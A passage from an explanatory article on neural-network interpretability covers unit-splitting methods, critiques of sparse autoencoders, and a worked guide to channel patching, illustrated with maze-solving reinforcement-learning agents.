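*PURE* (2024) relies on the same assumption about the layer below but leaves the network unchanged. It collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, calculates how much each lower-level unit contributed in each image, and groups images with similar contributions using k-means clustering. Each group becomes a "virtual" unit. In its main example, one unit splits into a virtual unit for hairy dogs and another for mazes.

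PURE has an advantage over Hesse and colleagues' method because it needs no class labels. But a virtual unit only classifies the original unit's activations. Hesse and colleagues object that it isn't part of the network, so it is difficult or impossible to generate an image that maximises it. For the same reason, it is difficult or impossible for a researcher to switch off the "maze" half and keep the "dog" half.

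*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It groups a unit's strongest activations by the contributions from the layer below, as PURE does, but its clustering method determines the number of groups from the data. It then creates a real subunit for each group and divides the original incoming weights among them. If one group depends much more than the others on a particular lower unit, its subunit gets the whole weight from that unit; if no group does, the subunits share the weight equally. The divided weights always add up to the original ones, so the subunits add up to the original unit and no residual is needed.

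The main experiments used DINOv2, a vision transformer, so they provide only indirect evidence about convolutional channels. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the 768 units in a layer. Bağcı and colleagues scored, out of 100, how similar the network's internal representations were at the positions that activated a unit most strongly. The average score rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. Splitting the weights at random did substantially worse, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more units.

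A second test measured how well a single named concept predicted a unit's activation over a whole set of images. The average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.34. That is a large improvement, but the correlation is still weak, so most subunits are far from being detectors of one nameable thing.

DUNE handles 1-by-1 convolutions but not the larger filters that make up much of a typical convolutional network. It can make units more selective, but because it splits each unit separately, several subunits from different units may still carry the same concept.

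### Whether autoencoders impose the features they report

Critics of sparse autoencoders argue that the features may come from the method instead of the network. The researcher chooses the number of dictionary entries and the penalty λ, so a dictionary with eight times as many entries as channels doesn't show that the layer represents eight times as many features as channels.

Theory supports this worry. Autoencoders are known to split one feature over several entries, or to blend features together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives both errors from the autoencoder's task of copying activations accurately while using few entries. It finds that the errors arise when features often occur together, and that they can affect small dictionaries as well as large ones. Gorton's double-curve entry could be an error of this kind, but so could the single-curve entries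 that replaced it as λ rose. Changing λ shows that the answer depends on the penalty, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

Experiments also support the objection. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. If a dictionary described features that exist in the network, repeated runs should find mostly the same ones. Bağcı and colleagues trained each type of autoencoder three times on the same DINOv2 activations, with different starting weights, and matched up the resulting directions. The average similarity was 13% for the basic type, 87% for a type designed to be stable, and 92% for DUNE.

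*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem. A dictionary lists separate directions and discards how they are arranged, although the arrangement can be meaningful. For example, a network may place the days of the week in a shared plane because they form a cycle. Curve orientations also form a cycle, so the "missing" curve detectors might be extra points on a continuous ring, and a larger dictionary might find more points between them. In that case, the layer would have no definite number of curve features.

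For InceptionV1, the best reply is that Gorton tested the curve entries on drawings, whose orientation and radius the experimenter controls. The autoencoder received no information about orientation during training, yet some of its entries responded to curves at exactly the orientations where the channels left gaps. Errors in the dictionary would be unlikely to produce such an orderly pattern. The network's next layer could also compute the same features, because the autoencoder computes each entry with a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU, as a convolutional filter does, though this doesn't prove that the next layer does so.

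Results from the splitting methods also count against part of the objection. These methods use the network's own weights and reproduce the original unit exactly, and the results still include units that respond to unrelated things for different reasons. So polysemantic units are not merely a product of autoencoders, though particular dictionary entries may be.

A more direct reply is to change a feature and see what the network does. Bağcı and colleagues did this with a model that captions photographs. They suppressed the subunits that most supported answering "yes" to a question such as whether the picture contained a cake. Across about 3,000 pairs of images and objects, they compared how often the object disappeared from the caption with how many of the other objects remained. At several levels of removal, suppressing DUNE's subunits preserved more of the other objects than suppressing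 the original units or the entries of four types of sparse autoencoder. The subunits therefore affect the output fairly specifically, which scores based on top images could not have shown.

None of this settles how many features a convolutional layer holds. Bereska and colleagues propose an estimate based on each dictionary entry's share p_i of the total activation:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Four equally active entries give F = 4. If one entry accounts for 70% of the activation and three others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of channels gives the effective number of features per channel, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models, where the true number is known, the estimate correlated with it at r = 0.94.

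In several image networks, including a ResNet-18, training against adversarial examples sometimes raised the number of effective features by this measure and sometimes lowered it, depending on how hard the task was relative to the network's size. The amount of superposition may therefore vary between networks of the same design. But nobody knows the true features of a trained image classifier, so the estimate is only as reliable as the autoencoder that supplies the entries.

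## How to patch a single channel

Channel patching combines two runs of the same network. An experimenter records one channel's activations on one image (the donor), copies them into the network's run on another image (the receiver), and measures how far the network's decision moves. If it moves towards the donor's decision, the channel probably carries decision-relevant information, meaning a difference between the two images that later layers act on. Ablation would erase this information along with everything else in the channel.

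### The procedure

1. Choose a receiver, a donor, and a score that measures the decision. Run the network normally on both images and note their scores.
2. During the donor's run, record the channel's activations at every position.
3. Run the network on the receiver again. When the run reaches the channel's layer, overwrite that channel with the recorded activations and leave the layer's other channels alone.
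4. Let the later layers finish the run with this mixture of values.
5. Compare the patched score with the two normal scores:

effect = (receiver score − patched score) / (receiver score − donor score)

An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and an effect of 1 means it moved the score all the way to the donor's. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the effect can also fall outside this range, because a patch can overshoot the donor's score or move the score away from it. The formula is unreliable when the two normal scores are close together, because it then divides by a number near zero.

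The choice of score can change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer the difference between two logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Suppose the network has to tell a handwritten 7 from a 1. A channel that responds to any long stroke may raise both logits equally, which correctly has no effect on their difference. Probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others. If 7 and 1 are the only options, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "7" from 27% to 73% when the difference starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it starts at 4.

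Logit differences can mislead too, because a patch that breaks the network's processing may leave the two logits about equal. If the receiver's score is 4 and the donor's is −1, a patched score of 0 gives an effect of 0.8, as if the patch had transferred most of the donor's decision. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at each logit separately. If the logit for "7" fell sharply and the logit for "1" did not rise, damage is a likely explanation.

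### Where the method comes from

Channel patching is a form of activation patching, which researchers have developed mostly on language models. Activation patching has several names because it comes from several lines of work.

The oldest is causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used it to study gender bias in language models, with single neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) as mediators. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the main quantity, the natural indirect effect. To measure it, researchers give the model the original sentence but set the mediator to the value it takes when they change the gender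 in the sentence. In the terms used here, the original sentence is the receiver and the changed one is the donor.

Interchange interventions, also from 2020, perform the same operation, but to test whether a network's internal steps match those of a proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines an interchange intervention as the network's output for a "base" input when some of its internal values are set to those a "source" input would have produced. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers first used the method on language inference and later extended it to computer vision.

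Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. If the hypothesis is right, some activations can be replaced with activations from certain other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. An experimenter draws such inputs at random, copies their activations in, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. The term "resampling", for patching from randomly drawn donors, comes from this method. Geiger (2025) describes activation patching, mediation analysis and causal scrubbing in one mathematical framework, so they differ mainly in how the experimenter picks donors and what result would count against the hypothesis.

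### Telling a 7 from a 1

An exercise in Northeastern University's *Activation Patching*, a set of lecture notes, uses a convolutional network with 64 channels in its last convolutional layer. Students patch them one at a time to find which matters most for telling 7s from 1s. The arithmetic is easier to follow with three channels, each reduced to a single number by averaging over its positions. Suppose the score is

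score = a₁ − a₂ + 0.5 a₃

and the network answers "7" if the score is positive and "1" if it is negative. The receiver is a 7 with channel values (4, 1, 2), so its score is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. The donor is a 1 with values (1, 3, 2) and a score of 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The gap between them is 5.

Copying channel 1 from the donor gives (1, 1, 2) and a score of 1, so the effect is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Copying channel 2 gives (4, 3, 2) and a score of 2, an effect of 0.4. Channel 3 is also 2 in the donor, so copying it has no effect. None of these patches makes the score negative, so the network still outputs "7". Copying channels 1 and 2 together lowers the score to −1 and changes the output to "1".

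Someone who only counted changed answers would conclude that no channel matters when the 7 is the receiver, but that channels 1 and 2 both matter when the 1 is the receiver. Copying channel 1 from the 7 into the 1 gives (4, 3, 2) and a score of 2, while copying channel 2 gives (1, 1, 2) and a score of 1. The effects are still 0.6 and 0.4, but either patch alone now changes the answer because the 1 starts closer to the boundary between the two answers. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores when searching for important components, though they consider accuracy a reasonable measure for confirming a finding.

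The effects add up to 1 and stay the same when the donor and receiver are swapped only because this score is a weighted sum. Suppose a later filter computes ReLU(a + b − 1) from two channels, each of which is either 0 or 1. The filter is active only if both channels are. If both are 1 in the receiver and 0 in the donor, patching either channel switches the filter off, so each has an effect of 1. In the other direction, patching one channel leaves the output at 0, so each has an effect of 0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the reverse pattern for a component that needs only one of its two inputs. It is therefore worth patching in both directions. Patching into the image that shows the behaviour tests whether the channel is necessary for it there, and patching from that image into the other tests whether the channel is enough to restore it.

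Patching several components together can also have a larger effect than you would expect from patching each one alone. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched several neighbouring layers at once and typically found a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend starting with single patches and moving to groups only when the single effects are small.

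A full sweep takes one extra run per channel for each pair of images. Attribution patching takes fewer runs because it estimates the effect of each patch, multiplying the difference between donor and receiver activations by the gradient of the score with respect to those activations. For channel 1 above, the estimate is (1 − 4) × 1 = −3, which is exact because the score is linear. In a real network the estimate is only approximate, so researchers can use it to choose which channels to actually patch.

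### Patching and ablation on the same numbers

Setting a channel to zero in the 7 gives quite different results from patching it:

| Channel | Value in the 7 | Value in the 1 | Score after patching | Score after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Zeroing channel 3 lowers the score by 1, even though the channel doesn't distinguish these two images. Its constant value of 2 adds 1 to the score for both, and zeroing removes that contribution. For channel 2, zeroing and patching change the score in opposite directions. Zeroing raises it from 4 to 5 because it removes a little evidence for "1", whereas patching lowers it to 2 because it brings in the donor's stronger evidence for "1".

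Mean ablation comes closer here. If the dataset consisted only of these two images, the channel means would be 2.5, 2 and 2. Replacing channels 1, 2 and 3 with their means would lower the score by 1.5, 1 and 0, which is half the effect of each patch. But a real dataset would also contain the other eight digits. If channel 3 were inactive for most of them, its mean would be well below 2, and mean ablation would again show an effect for channel 3, even though its activation is the same for this 7 and this 1.

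Both results for channel 3 are correct. Zeroing shows that the 7's score partly depends on channel 3, and patching shows that the channel doesn't help to separate this 7 from this 1. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same distinction with a language model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these sentences finds the components that deal with the person, but misses those that make the model answer with a country, because the model uses them for both sentences. A patch effect of zero therefore can't show that the network ignores a channel.

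### When channels share features

The effect of patching a channel is not a property of the channel alone, though it can look like one in the 7-and-1 example, where each channel has a fixed weight in the score. The earlier layout with three features in two channels shows why. Its channel values are (1, 0) for fur, (−0.5, 0.866) for wheels and (−0.5, −0.866) for feathers, and a ReLU follows each reading.

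Suppose the receiver image shows a wheel, the donor image shows feathers, and the score is the wheel reading minus the feather reading. The receiver scores 1 and the donor −1. Channel 1 is −0.5 in both images, so patching it changes nothing. Patching channel 2 changes the receiver's values to (−0.5, −0.866), the same as the donor's, so the effect is 1. On this evidence, only channel 2 affects the score.

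If the donor instead shows fur and the score is the wheel reading minus the fur reading, the receiver again scores 1 and the donor −1. Patching channel 1 gives (1, 0.866). The fur reading becomes 1 and the wheel reading drops to 0.25, so the score is −0.75 and the effect is 1.75/2 = 0.875. Patching channel 2 gives (−0.5, 0). The wheel reading is 0.25 and the fur reading is 0, so the effect is 0.375. Channel 1 was irrelevant before and is now more important than channel 2, although the receiver and the network are the same.

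Patching in channel 2 from the fur image also produces a feather reading of 0.25, although neither image contains feathers, because no single feature would produce the combination (−0.5, 0). Such mixtures are one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a patch.

The effect of patching a channel therefore depends on the pair of inputs as well as the channel, and even an effect of 1 doesn't show that a feature lies along the channel. Patching channel 2 transferred everything between wheels and feathers because the difference between them lies along that channel, although neither feature does. Subtracting wheels (−0.5, 0.866) from feathers (−0.5, −0.866) leaves (0, −1.732), which has no component in channel 1. For wheels and fur, the difference is (1.5, −0.866), which has components in both channels.

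An experimenter can patch along such a mixture directly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching one neuron as the special case of a more general operation that replaces activity in any chosen subspace. For a single direction v of length 1, with x and d as the receiver's and donor's channel values, the patched values are

x′ = x + (v · (d − x)) v

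If v is (1, 0), the patch replaces only channel 1. If v is (0.866, −0.5), it moves the wheel image all the way to the fur image in one step. Comparing channels with fitted directions this way would test alignment by their effect on the decision, rather than by labels as in the earlier comparisons.

There is some evidence that a channel's effect also depends on the pair of images in a real convolutional network. In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project at Stanford, Rathi and Yu patched single channels in GoogLeNet. They took 256 ImageNet photographs and altered each one slightly so that the network gave a wrong answer. The original was the donor and the altered copy was the receiver. In one example, the average effect of a channel was 0.002 and the largest was 0.208. Across all 256 photographs, 184 different channels ranked first by effect. There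 were still 54 different top-ranked channels when they used one photograph with 256 wrong labels, and 87 when they used 256 photographs with one wrong label.

Rathi and Yu also report that the largest effects are significantly above zero, but this is weak evidence, because the highest of several thousand values would probably be above zero even if every effect were noise. The size of the gap is more convincing, as is the fact that 254 of the 256 top channels were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu suggest that so few were in earlier layers because those layers process both versions of a photograph in much the same way. Another possible reason is that patching one early channel leaves the alteration in all the other early channels, which can pass it on.

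### Choosing the donor and receiver

The altered photographs show where the network's processing diverges, but it is hard to tell what property the alteration changed. To identify what information a channel carries, we should use images that differ in one known property. A 7 and a 1 by different writers may also differ in slant and thickness, and patching a channel could have an effect because of any of these differences. A better donor for a 7 is the same 7 with its top bar erased. If patching a channel from that donor moves the answer towards "1", the information transferred must concern the bar or something that follows from it.

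The experimenter could also make a donor by adding random noise to the receiver, but this is riskier. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on sentences that a language model has to complete with the right name. When they replaced one name with another, restoring one group of attention heads fully recovered the model's preference for the right answer (a normalised effect of 1.04). When they added noise to the name instead, restoring the same heads recovered only about half (0.49). They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing the name.

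The result also depends on which property differs between the two inputs. When Zhang and Nanda replaced one name, their patches missed most of the three heads that directly supply the answer. When they replaced a different name, almost every technique they tried found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using inputs that differ narrowly to search for what a component tracks, then a wide variety of inputs to confirm the explanation.

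Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used a set of such pairs to study a transformer they had trained to report one digit of a number N in base B, where D gives the digit's position. They patched the information that flows to the output from the position in the input where the model reads D. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the model's answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. This route therefore passed on only D, even though a simple linear readout at the same input position could recover the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly (R² = 0.96).

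Matched pairs aren't always possible, and a channel may respond to something the experimenter never thought to vary. A complementary approach uses donors that share the property being tested with the receiver but differ in almost everything else. If a channel carries only the location of a goal, patching in its activations from any other image with the goal in the same place should not change the decision, while patching in those from an image with the goal elsewhere should. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of donor in a network that navigates mazes to find cheese.

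Suppose a channel adds 3 to the score if the goal is on the right and 1 if there is a wall in the centre. The receiver has its goal on the left and a central wall, so the channel adds 1. Half of all donors have a central wall. Donors with the goal on the left change the score by 0 or −1, an average size of 0.5. Donors with the goal on the right change it by 3 or 2, an average of 2.5. The average of 2.5 shows that the channel carries the goal's location, and the average of 0.5 shows that it also carries something else. A single matched pair differing only in the goal's location would have shown only that the channel carries the location.

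Donors that share the property often lead to the same decision as the receiver, which makes the denominator of the normalised effect close to zero. In this case, the raw change in the score or the share of decisions that change is a better measure. Averaging the effect over many donors also helps, and unlike in mean ablation, every patched value still comes from a real image.

### Control channels

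Patching a channel may affect a decision simply because the channel is active and later layers give it large weights. To control for this, researchers also patch randomly chosen channels with the same donors. Mini and colleagues compared 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese with 11 random channels from the rest of the layer. The two sets must be the same size because patching more channels usually disturbs the network more.

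*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of a language model, uses this kind of control and another for the donor. The first control patches the same number of random attention heads from outside the proposed mechanism. The second patches the proposed heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but entirely different words. The effect counts as evidence for the mechanism only if it is larger than the effect of either control.

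Random channels can be a weak control because many may be nearly inactive on the images used, so copying them changes almost nothing. A fairer control would use channels whose activations differ between donor and receiver about as much as the tested channel's do. If an experimenter picked a channel because it had the largest effect in a sweep, the effect also needs to replicate on new pairs of images.

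Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Patching a channel in such a network will still change the output because the two are connected, so a change in the output alone does not show that training gave the channel a particular role.

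### Whole maps, single positions and alignment

A channel is a grid, and the examples so far have ignored where in the grid its activations lie. Consider a channel with four positions in a row. The receiver has an object on the left and gives (5, 0, 0, 0), and the donor has the same object on the right and gives (0, 0, 0, 5). The experimenter could copy the whole row or only one position:

- Copying everything gives (0, 0, 0, 5), which moves the object's signal from left to right.
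- Copying only the last position gives (5, 0, 0, 5), which adds a second signal.
- Copying only the first position gives (0, 0, 0, 0), which removes the original signal.

If later layers only use the channel's average, the first patch has no effect, because the average is 1.25 before and after. The second doubles the average and the third reduces it to zero. But a network that has to find the object may respond strongly to the first patch. Copying the whole map is the natural choice for testing the channel as a unit, and copying single positions can then show whether location matters. Mini and colleagues also set single activations to values they chose themselves, which is an edit rather than a patch because the values didn't come from a donor image.

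Copying whole maps causes a problem when objects are in different places in the two images. Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to ears, and a later filter computes ReLU(fur + ears − 6) at each position. The receiver shows a dog on the left, where both channels are 5, so the filter gives 4. The donor shows a similar dog on the right. Patching the fur channel puts the fur on the right but leaves the ears on the left. The sum is now at most 5 at every position, so the filter gives 0 everywhere. The network may stop recognising the dog, even though the fur channel responded to fur in both images. An experimenter could easily mistake this for evidence that the channel encodes some difference between the two dogs.

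If the experimenter makes one image by editing the other, the two line up everywhere except in the edited part. Rathi and Yu's altered photographs line up for this reason, and Zhang and Nanda similarly replaced words with others of the same length in tokens, the units into which text is split for a language model. With separate photographs, the experimenter can crop them so that the objects have the same position and size, or shift the donor before recording its activations. The experimenter can also test the effect of misalignment by patching from a shifted copy of the receiver. If that changes the decision about as much as the real donor does, misalignment alone could account for the effect.

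## What channel patching found in game-playing networks

Misalignment is less of a problem in a simple video game than in photographs, because every image shares the same grid. If two mazes have the goal in the same square, a patch from one to the other keeps the goal in the same place, even if the walls differ. Mini and colleagues used this to test whether 11 channels in a maze-playing network carry only the location of the goal. Their patches are good evidence that the channels carry the location, but also suggest that they carry something more. Later work on two other games found that the same channels served several targets in one network, while each channel stored moves in a particular direction in the other.

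### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The network controls a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained it for an earlier study with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to rewards more likely. They rewarded it for reaching the cheese. At each step, the network takes in an image of the whole maze and outputs the probabilities of moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, so each move depends only on the current image.

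During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to each place. The two routes split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to succeed when the cheese was close to the top-right corner or to the decision square. A simple classifier that used three such distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

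If a patch replaces the cheese's location with one far from the corner, the mouse may well head for the corner anyway, as it often does when the cheese really is far away. So even if a set of channels carried the location perfectly, patching them would not always send the mouse to the patched-in location.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues studied the output of a residual block about halfway through the network, which has 32,768 activations in 128 channels of 16 by 16. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the activations. When they subtracted this difference, the "cheese vector", from the layer's activations at every step, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time. The vector from one maze also worked in others, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The vector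 therefore seems to depend much more on the cheese's position than on the walls.

The cheese vector covers the whole layer, so one of the researchers looked through the channels it affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. In their first post about the work, Mini and colleagues reported that setting this channel to zero "reliably but subtly" weakened the mouse's attraction to cheese and had no other effect that they noticed. When they then moved the cheese around, the positive values in 11 of the layer's 128 channels visibly moved with it.

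Such channels may form only partway through the network. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected the channels of a maze network from the same family. First-layer channels responded to walls, paths and corners, and a few channels in a somewhat later layer seemed to pick out the mouse. Neither layer had a channel that picked out the cheese. This is weak evidence, because several channels could together encode the cheese's location.

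Finding 11 such channels is already evidence against the idea that only one channel detects the feature. But watching their positive values move doesn't show whether the channels also carry other information, or whether later layers use them.

### Patching from other mazes

Mini and colleagues patched all 11 channels together, using random mazes as donors. Some donors had the cheese in the same place as the receiver, and others had it elsewhere. They reused one recording from the donor for every mouse position in the receiver, so the two images could differ in the mouse's position as well as in the walls.

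In 200 mazes, patching in activations from donor mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the donor had the cheese in the same place. This gap is the main evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location and that later layers use it. Both conditions used random donor mazes and replaced the same channels, so any general disruption from patching should have affected them about equally.

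The 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how often moving the cheese itself would change the action. Moving it might not change the action, because a decision square has only a few exits, and the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one or be too far away to attract the mouse. If moving the cheese changed the action in 50% of mazes, the patch would have most of the effect of moving the cheese, but if the figure were 80%, the patch would have only half.

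The 11% is a more direct problem for the hypothesis that the channels carry only the cheese's location, because that hypothesis predicts 0%. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than that location. Their experiment doesn't identify what that is. It could be the walls or the mouse's position, since the donor could differ in both.

They also plotted the mouse's preferred direction at every square of individual mazes. The mouse went to the location of the donor's cheese when that was near the top-right corner, but usually still went to the top right when the donor's cheese was at the bottom right. This fits how the unpatched network treats real cheese, but the result is weaker evidence for distant locations, because a mouse heading for the corner might be responding to distant cheese or to no cheese.

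### A weaker result on a different measure

Mini and colleagues also measured how much patching changed the probabilities of all actions. For each open square in a maze, they calculated the share of probability that moved from some actions to others, then averaged this over all open squares and over 30 mazes. They did the same for the 11 random control channels, and also report figures for channel 55 alone and for channel 52, which they picked at random.

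| Channels patched | Donor has cheese in the same place | Donor has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

This measure gives much weaker evidence that the channels mainly carry the cheese's location. Donors with the cheese in the same place had 70% as much effect as donors with it in a random place (0.88/1.26), compared with just over a quarter at the decision square (11/40).

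The two measures can disagree because the average treats all squares alike. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares. A patch that lowers the probability of turning towards the cheese from 94% to 6% at the decision square, and changes nothing else, gives an average change of 0.88 percentage points. A patch that shifts the probabilities by 0.88 percentage points at every square gives the same average, although it would hardly ever change the most likely action. Mini and colleagues mention this weakness. Results at the decision square are more relevant to whether the channels affect the choice between cheese and corner, while the average also includes small effects unrelated to that choice.

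Alex Turner, who supervised the project, thought the averages were somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis predicts that donors with the cheese in the same place should have no effect through the cheese-tracking channels, but they had more effect through those channels (0.88%) than through the random ones (0.60%). The researchers suggest that the channels they selected have an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions, and cite the figures for channels 55 and 52 as evidence.

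That could explain why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, but not why it is above zero. If a channel carried only the cheese's location, patching in its activations from a donor with the cheese in the same place would change nothing, however strongly the channel influences later layers. The averages, like the 11% at the decision square, therefore support the conclusion that these channels also carry some other information.

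Comparing the two donors for the same channels avoids unequal influence between channels. Moving the cheese to a random place increased the effect by 43% for the 11 cheese-tracking channels and by 72% for channel 55. It made no difference for channel 52, and the effect was slightly smaller for the random channels, which is probably noise in a sample of 30 mazes. So the location of the cheese matters much more for the chosen channels than for the controls, though it doesn't account for everything the chosen channels do. However, channel 52 is a weak control because it is only one channel, and it had so little effect with either donor that a dependence on location would have been hard to detect.

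### Setting one activation by hand

In a separate experiment, Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55's 16-by-16 grid, and set that single activation to +5.5. The mouse often went to the chosen region and ignored the real cheese. This is strong evidence that channel 55 can influence where the mouse goes, because the edit changed only one of 32,768 activations. But the researchers had tuned the value on one maze, so the edit shows how later layers respond to a strong artificial signal, whereas resampling tests what the channel's normal activations carry.

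Some locations were much harder to reach than others. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and calculated a normalised path probability:

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · π_t)^(1/t)

where π_i is the probability of taking the correct action at step i of the direct route, which has t steps. If a route has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their product is 0.243 and P is 0.62. Taking the root makes short and long routes comparable, but it also means that P is not the chance of reaching the target. With ten steps at a probability of 0.647 each, the mouse would follow the whole route only 1.3% of the time.

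In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average path probability (P) of 0.647. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised it to 0.695, so the other channels added a little. Placing real cheese on the target square raised it further. The edits increased P for targets at every distance from the usual route to the top right, but targets far from that route remained harder to reach.

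Real cheese had a stronger effect than the edits, which Mini and colleagues take as a sign that the network has other mechanisms for finding cheese, outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, but part of the gap may arise because the edits are crude. Real cheese could change several neighbouring activations in each channel, by amounts that differ between channels, and a single +1.0 in each wouldn't reproduce that pattern. A fairer test would copy all 11 channels from a donor with cheese on the target square. Any remaining gap would have to come from the other 117 channels.

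The hand edits also showed that the 11 channels all follow the cheese but don't all affect the network's decision in the same way. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42's effect was limited to certain parts of the maze. For some of their analysis, Mini and colleagues edited only seven "effective" channels and left out 7, 42, 44 and 99.

Mini and colleagues also tested whether the negative values in channel 55 matter. The next block starts with a ReLU, which removes them, but the residual connection carries them past that block to later layers. Replacing the negative values with a constant left the mouse about as easy to redirect as before, though it was slightly less attracted to the real cheese. The channel's effect on the mouse therefore seems to come mostly from its positive values.

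A commenter on the original post asked why the researchers describe channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that he uses "motivation" for the whole chain of computations that draws the mouse towards the cheese, including the part that registers its location. On that definition, the two descriptions are compatible. The patches support the narrower description, that the channel encodes location, because they varied the location and not, for example, how strongly the mouse prefers cheese to the corner.

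### Channel 121 and the direction to go

A follow-up project in 2023 looked at the last convolutional layer of the same network, where the channels are closer to the choice of action. The researcher built two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in the first and right in the second. The activations of channel 121 summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Across random mazes with the cheese in the training region, a sum above 30 almost always meant that the cheese lay up the maze from the mouse.

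When the cheese was outside that region, the same high values often occurred when the route to the cheese led elsewhere. At decision squares, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moves to the right. When its sum was above 30 in such mazes, the mouse went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was to the right in only 33% of cases.

The feature that channel 121 seems to detect depends on which mazes one examines. In the training mazes, "the cheese is up", "the corner is up" and "go up" usually coincide, so someone who tested only those mazes could call the channel a cheese-direction detector. Results from mazes where the three differ favour the "go up" interpretation.

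To test whether the network uses this signal, the researcher zeroed channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so moving up is often a mistake in these mazes. With the channel zeroed, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. In 15.7% of mazes it found the cheese only with the channel zeroed, and in 3.5% only with the channel intact. The channel is often close to zero when the route doesn't lead up, so zero is a fairly natural value for it.

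Although this experiment ablated the channel rather than patching it, it is convincing evidence that the network uses the channel, because the researcher predicted the direction of the change from the channel's apparent role. We can't infer much about other mazes from the size of the improvement, since the researcher chose mazes where the "go up" signal would be harmful. Channel 121 also doesn't seem to be the only channel that controls upward moves. The researcher found another that appears to favour moving up and one that appears to favour "down or left". When the researcher zeroed 16 of the most important channels in one maze, the mouse's preferred directions changed a lot, but it would still have reached the cheese.

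### One set of channels for several targets

The maze has only one kind of goal, so it can't show whether a network would represent different goals in separate channels. A project published in 2026 addressed this with Heist, a game from the same collection. The player has to collect up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researcher trained a network with five convolutional layers and looked for channels that tracked each object.

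The main comparison used a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step along a single route, the researcher swapped in each of four objects and recorded how the channels responded. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active for all four objects, but at different average levels. As the player moved, the averages for the four objects rose and fell together, with mean correlations of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

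A network can use such a code because later layers can distinguish between levels. Suppose a channel's value a is 1 for the gem and 3 for a key. A later filter that computes ReLU(a − 2) then outputs 0 for the gem and 1 for the key. But a level can be ambiguous if the channel's value also rises as the player gets closer to an object, because a nearby gem could then produce the same value as a distant key.

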